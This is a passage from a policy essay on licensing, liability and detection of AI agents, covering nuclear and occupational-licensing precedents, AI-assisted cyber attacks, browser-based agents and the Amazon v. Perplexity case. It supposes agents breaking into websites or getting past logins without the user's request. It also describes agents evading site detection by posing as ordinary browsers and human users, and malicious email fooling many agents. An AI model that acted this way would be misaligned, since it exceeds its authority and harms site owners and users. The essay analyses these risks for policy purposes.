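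Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, roughly four times the American pool. Japanese law didn't cap the operator's liability, but the company couldn't pay that much by itself and survived only with government support.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

The NRC says the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Critics call it a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure against harm above $16.3 billion. Supporters reply that no owner could pay $100 billion anyway, so bankruptcy would limit its liability even without the Act. The pool also guarantees victims far more money than most companies could provide alone.

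Both points are right, and much of the disagreement is about the size of the subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000.

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how likely a disaster is, which nobody can measure directly. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm, the pool would leave $83.7 billion unpaid. That uncovered risk is worth $837,000 a year for each reactor if the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, and $8.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000.

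A cap on liability for AI disasters would cause the same dispute, with even less evidence to settle it, since engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades. Everyday losses from agents, such as misdirected payments, are easier to insure because they happen more often, which gives insurers more cases to learn from than rare disasters like Fukushima do.

### Do licences mainly protect the people who have them?

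More than a fifth of American workers now have an occupational licence or government certification, whereas in the early 1950s about 5% needed a licence. Supporters of licensing usually argue that customers can't judge whether, say, an electrician is competent. The usual objection is that people already in the trade set the entry requirements, then charge more because they have fewer competitors.

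Research mostly supports the objection that licensing raises prices. A 2015 White House review reported that 9 of 11 studies linked stricter licensing to higher prices, but only 2 of 12 linked it to better quality. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) examined the teeth of new US Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more.

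Farronato and colleagues found much the same on an online platform for home improvements. Where licensing was stricter, there were fewer competitors and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. Customers seemed to care more about reviews and price than about whether a tradesman had a licence.

Licences also keep people out of occupations. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared states that license an occupation with states that don't, and estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by 29%. Consumers valued the licensed service somewhat more, but consumers and workers together were worse off overall.

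Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths in the United States by 6% to 8% in the early twentieth century. Some midwives then had little training, and a simple hygiene mistake could kill. Licensing seems most worthwhile when the harm is severe and the requirement directly addresses its cause.

This evidence favours strict conditions on agents' use of unrestricted credentials and very light ones on everything else. Fixed fees would be especially hard on small operators. If a licence cost £10,000 a year, the wholesaler with 40 invoices a day would pay about £1 per invoice, while a retailer with a million invoices a year would pay a penny. That difference alone could easily lead the retailer to support the licence.

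Licensing bodies can also shut out competitors when established firms run them. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board could be subject to competition law unless the state actively supervised it. A board of established AI suppliers would be similarly tempted to classify start-ups' products as unsafe.

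The findings on quality apply less well to AI agents than those on prices. A customer can see that a painter has done a bad job and leave a poor review, so competition already gives customers some of the protection a licence would. The supplier whose website an agent breaks into isn't a customer and can't choose a better operator. Studies of customer satisfaction therefore can't show whether a licence would protect people in that position. An operator's licence also needn't require the years of training that account for much of the cost of entering a licensed trade.

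| Precedent | What needed approval | Who checked | Who paid for harm | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | The broker and, since 2017, the people in charge of its algorithms | The broker each year, with inspections by FINRA and the SEC | Knight bore its own trading loss | Automatic limits on each order, where firms had connected them |
| Website certificates | The authority's place on browsers' trusted lists | Auditors that the authorities hired | DigiNotar's owner lost the company | Browsers' power to withdraw trust, and public logs |
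| Cars | The driver and the vehicle | Driving examiners, vehicle inspectors and the police | Insurers, with a fund in Britain for victims of uninsured drivers | Restrictions on the youngest drivers, and insurance checks against a register |
| Nuclear power | The plant and its control-room staff | NRC inspectors and staff from other plants | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners up to the cap | Insurance has covered every claim so far, but it has never faced a very large accident |
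| Licensed trades | The individual worker | Boards, often made up of people in the trade | Usually the worker, the employer or an insurer | Basic standards for dangerous work such as midwifery |

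## Could the rules reach open-weight models, foreign operators and home users?

A licensing law might bind only the people willing to apply. Anyone can download an open-weight model and agent software for free and run an AI agent on a gaming computer at home, where a regulator would find it harder to detect than a nuclear plant or a stockbroker. Nobody has to approve the user, and the developer can't switch the model off afterwards.

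### Attackers won't apply for a licence

Cyber attacks that use AI have risen markedly since September, according to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are agent software that security teams originally used to test defences. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent framework, according to the FBI. The resellers supply access to commercial models, so a developer that checks its customers may see only the reseller.

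Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes cyber-security agencies that it is too late to keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users, because open-weight models have caught up with the leading ones.

A licensing law could still make some attackers easier to prosecute. Police who found someone running an unlicensed hacking agent could charge him with that alone, without proving he meant to break into a particular system, much as they can charge an unlicensed driver who hasn't crashed. But they would have to find him first, and he may be in a country that won't extradite him.

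For now, potential victims can protect themselves better than a licensing office could. The NCSC found that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks, which exploit familiar weaknesses. The frameworks are also easy to detect because they generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

### Where an unlicensed agent meets a regulated company

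Most operators aren't criminals, and their agents need services from regulated companies, such as payments, accounts or rented servers. A law could require those companies to ask for a licence or registration number before providing them. How well this works depends on what each company can see.

| Company | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card network | The amount, the payee, and any licensed payment firm or agent token involved | An agent using the customer's own login, or a payment in cryptocurrency |
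| Large platform | Agents that identify themselves, and heavy traffic from a data centre | Which software is operating a browser on a customer's own computer |
| Identity provider, which handles logins for other services | Which app received a token, and with what permissions | An agent that takes over after a person has logged in |
| Cloud host | Who pays, how much computing power they use, and where their traffic goes | What a model on a rented machine is doing, unless the host inspects the customer's data |
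| App store | The app's publisher and the permissions it requests | Changes to the model on the publisher's servers, or software people install from elsewhere |

Stronger login checks don't solve the identity provider's problem. A fingerprint check confirms that the right person was present when the session began, but that person can then leave an agent in control of the browser.

Cloud hosts could help most with foreign operators, who often rent servers in the countries they target. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. This would give investigators a name, but the name might belong to a front company or a victim of identity theft.

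An attacker who runs a model at home, steals files and sells them for cryptocurrency may avoid all five kinds of company, but a hobbyist whose agent shops and pays bills will deal with several of them. Checks at these companies would therefore mostly catch careless operators. That would still be useful, because an agent can do harm even when its operator has no criminal intent.

### An agent in the user's own browser

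The hardest agent to detect is one that works through the browser its user already has open. Suppose a customer of an online shop asks such an agent to buy printer ink:

1. She logs in as usual. The shop gives her browser a session cookie, a secret code that the browser sends back with each request to show that it is still logged in to her account.
2. She tells the agent what she wants.
3. The agent takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to its supplier's servers.
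4. A model there works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to click on the second result.
5. Her browser clicks and asks the shop for the next page, using the same cookie and the same home internet connection as before.

The shop's servers receive only the requests from her browser, not the screenshot or the instruction, which pass between her computer and the supplier. Each request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, but the browser writes that line itself and can put anything in it.

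The shop can look for unusual behaviour, such as clicks that come too fast or a mouse pointer that jumps across the page, but an agent can slow down and move the pointer more naturally. Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose agents make 200,000 of a shop's 10 million daily visits, and its detector blocks 90% of agent visits and 1% of human visits. It would block 180,000 agent visits and 98,000 human ones, so about a third of the blocked visits would be human. Some would probably come from disabled customers whose assistive software operates the browser for them.

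If the customer runs an open-weight model on her own computer, even the screenshots stay on that computer. Regulators then have no supplier to register and no outside server to inspect, and to the shop, the agent still looks like an ordinary customer.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this kind of agent in November 2025, and the case is still in court. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Comet works roughly as in the steps above, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

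Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports that Amazon alleged Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, so the two would look alike to a website in many ways even if Perplexity were not trying to disguise Comet.

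Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking law. A helpful precedent was the 2016 ruling against a company called Power Ventures by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that ruling, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users gave that party their passwords. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that an agent may break the law by entering a site that prohibits it, even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026), and overturned it on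 4 August.

The main question in the appeal was who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges held that the user does, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, which isn't the same as entering Amazon's servers, and this distinguished the case from Power Ventures. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for ordinary users to use an agent, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

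The decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Agents that are more autonomous or that contact a site's servers directly could still break the hacking law, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

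Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, this time relying on contract law. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling rests on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so proof that they did could reopen the hacking claim.

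Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so at least some of its requests presumably come from Meta's computers, which a shop can recognise much more easily than a customer's laptop.

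The August ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to choose the design that websites find hardest to detect. An agent that runs on the supplier's servers is easier to block and more exposed to a hacking claim than one that works through the user's browser.

The court's reasoning could also leave more victims of an agent's break-in with no one liable under the hacking law. Suppose an agent in a user's browser gets past a login without her asking it to. Under that reasoning, she accessed the site and the supplier didn't. But she didn't mean to break in, so she probably hasn't broken the hacking law either.

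### Four defendants who are hard to sue

Even under strict liability, the victim needs a defendant who can be found and can pay. The supplier that spent £20,000 investigating a break-in by somebody's agent could recover that money only if it identified the agent's operator and the operator could pay.

The operator may be hard to identify, because the supplier's log may contain only an internet address. An English court can order the internet provider to say whose address it was, though the legal work could easily cost thousands of pounds. The address might belong to a family whose computer an attacker had taken over. The agent may also be gone, like the open-source agents in Arbel and colleagues' story.

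Winning in an English court doesn't help if a foreign operator's assets are in a country that won't enforce the judgment. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes many civil judgments enforceable between the UK and most of the EU. But its specific rule for harm outside a contract covers only death, injury and damage to tangible property, so it wouldn't help with the cost of investigating a hacked website. The supplier could sue in the operator's own country, but few businesses would do that for £20,000.

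If a student with £600 in the bank ran the agent, strict liability would strengthen the supplier's claim, but the student still couldn't pay the damages. Making every home user buy insurance would be a heavy-handed way to solve this judgment-proof problem. A fund for victims would help the supplier more.

An open-weight developer may never have been paid by the operator, signed a contract with them or known who they are. The developer can't fix or recall downloaded copies, and the operator may have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. A disclaimer in the model's licence wouldn't bind a supplier harmed by the agent, because the supplier never agreed to it. But the supplier would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and that releasing the model was careless. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud and the agent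 harms another company. Holding the business liable is the most practical answer, since it chose the model and gave the agent access.

A government can make some foreign companies easier to reach by requiring them to appoint a local representative. The EU's AI Act does this for foreign developers of general-purpose models, but it exempts most free and open-source models. Requiring local insurance would help victims more, because a representative may have no money of its own.

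### What it would cost to close the gaps

The most direct way to detect an agent in a browser is to make the user's device prove what software it is running. A chip in the device would sign a statement that the browser was an approved, unmodified version, and websites could refuse anyone whose device didn't provide that statement. Google proposed such a system in 2023 and dropped it that November, after critics warned that websites could use it to shut out unapproved browsers. A determined user could still get around it by using a second computer to read the screen and control the mouse. Other users would need permission from a few large technology companies to use their own computers normally.

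Platforms would gain power over their competitors too. Zhang and Xu point out that automated use can weaken a platform's fraud-detection signals, which gives the platform a security reason to block agents. But according to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, which Amazon disputed. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon has its own shopping assistants and also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. The Ninth Circuit said the ban on Perplexity's assistant would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

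Amazon's best argument is that agents should identify themselves. An Amazon spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Perplexity had little reason to identify its assistant, because Amazon had already said the assistant wasn't welcome. A duty to identify agents would work much better if platforms could refuse them only for good reasons, and Senator Warner's bill proposes roughly that exchange.

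Hobbyists and researchers would bear costs that large companies would hardly notice. A volunteer who publishes agent software can't vet everyone who downloads it. Licensing hacking tools would slow down the security teams that use them for authorised tests, while criminals kept using the copies they already had. Restricting open-weight models could also hurt victims such as Hugging Face, which needed one to investigate OpenAI's attack.

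### Starting above a threshold

Supporters of licensing can answer many of these objections by exempting small users. For example, a law could require a licence only for operators whose agents act in the accounts of more than 10,000 other people or move more than £1 million a month. Andrew, whose agent booked the gym class, and the furniture wholesaler would both fall far below these thresholds. Meta would need a licence because Muse has millions of users.

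If the law treated each person who uses an agent in her own browser as the agent's operator, a supplier with 10 million customers could claim that it operates nothing and that every customer is below the threshold. The law should therefore count all the accounts in which a supplier's product acts, wherever the software runs. That would cover a company like Perplexity without requiring anything of its customers.

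A threshold based only on size would miss small operators with dangerous access. A two-person firm might hold unrestricted credentials for a hospital's records, and a researcher might test how well a model can hack when its safeguards are removed. Both should need approval, though a researcher who works only on a sealed network with no real data could reasonably be exempt.

Home users are harder to fit into the licensing tiers because many will give an agent their full banking password, which would put them in the strictest tier. Licensing them all would be impractical. Banks could instead offer every customer a separate login for agents, with a low spending limit and no power to add new payees. Customers who used it would need no licence, and the bank could block large mistaken payments without knowing which model they had downloaded.

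If small users were exempt, one malicious email could still fool the agents of thousands of home users who run the same open-weight model. Bank limits would cap each person's loss, but with no licensed operator involved, nobody would be responsible for warning these users or sending them a corrected model.
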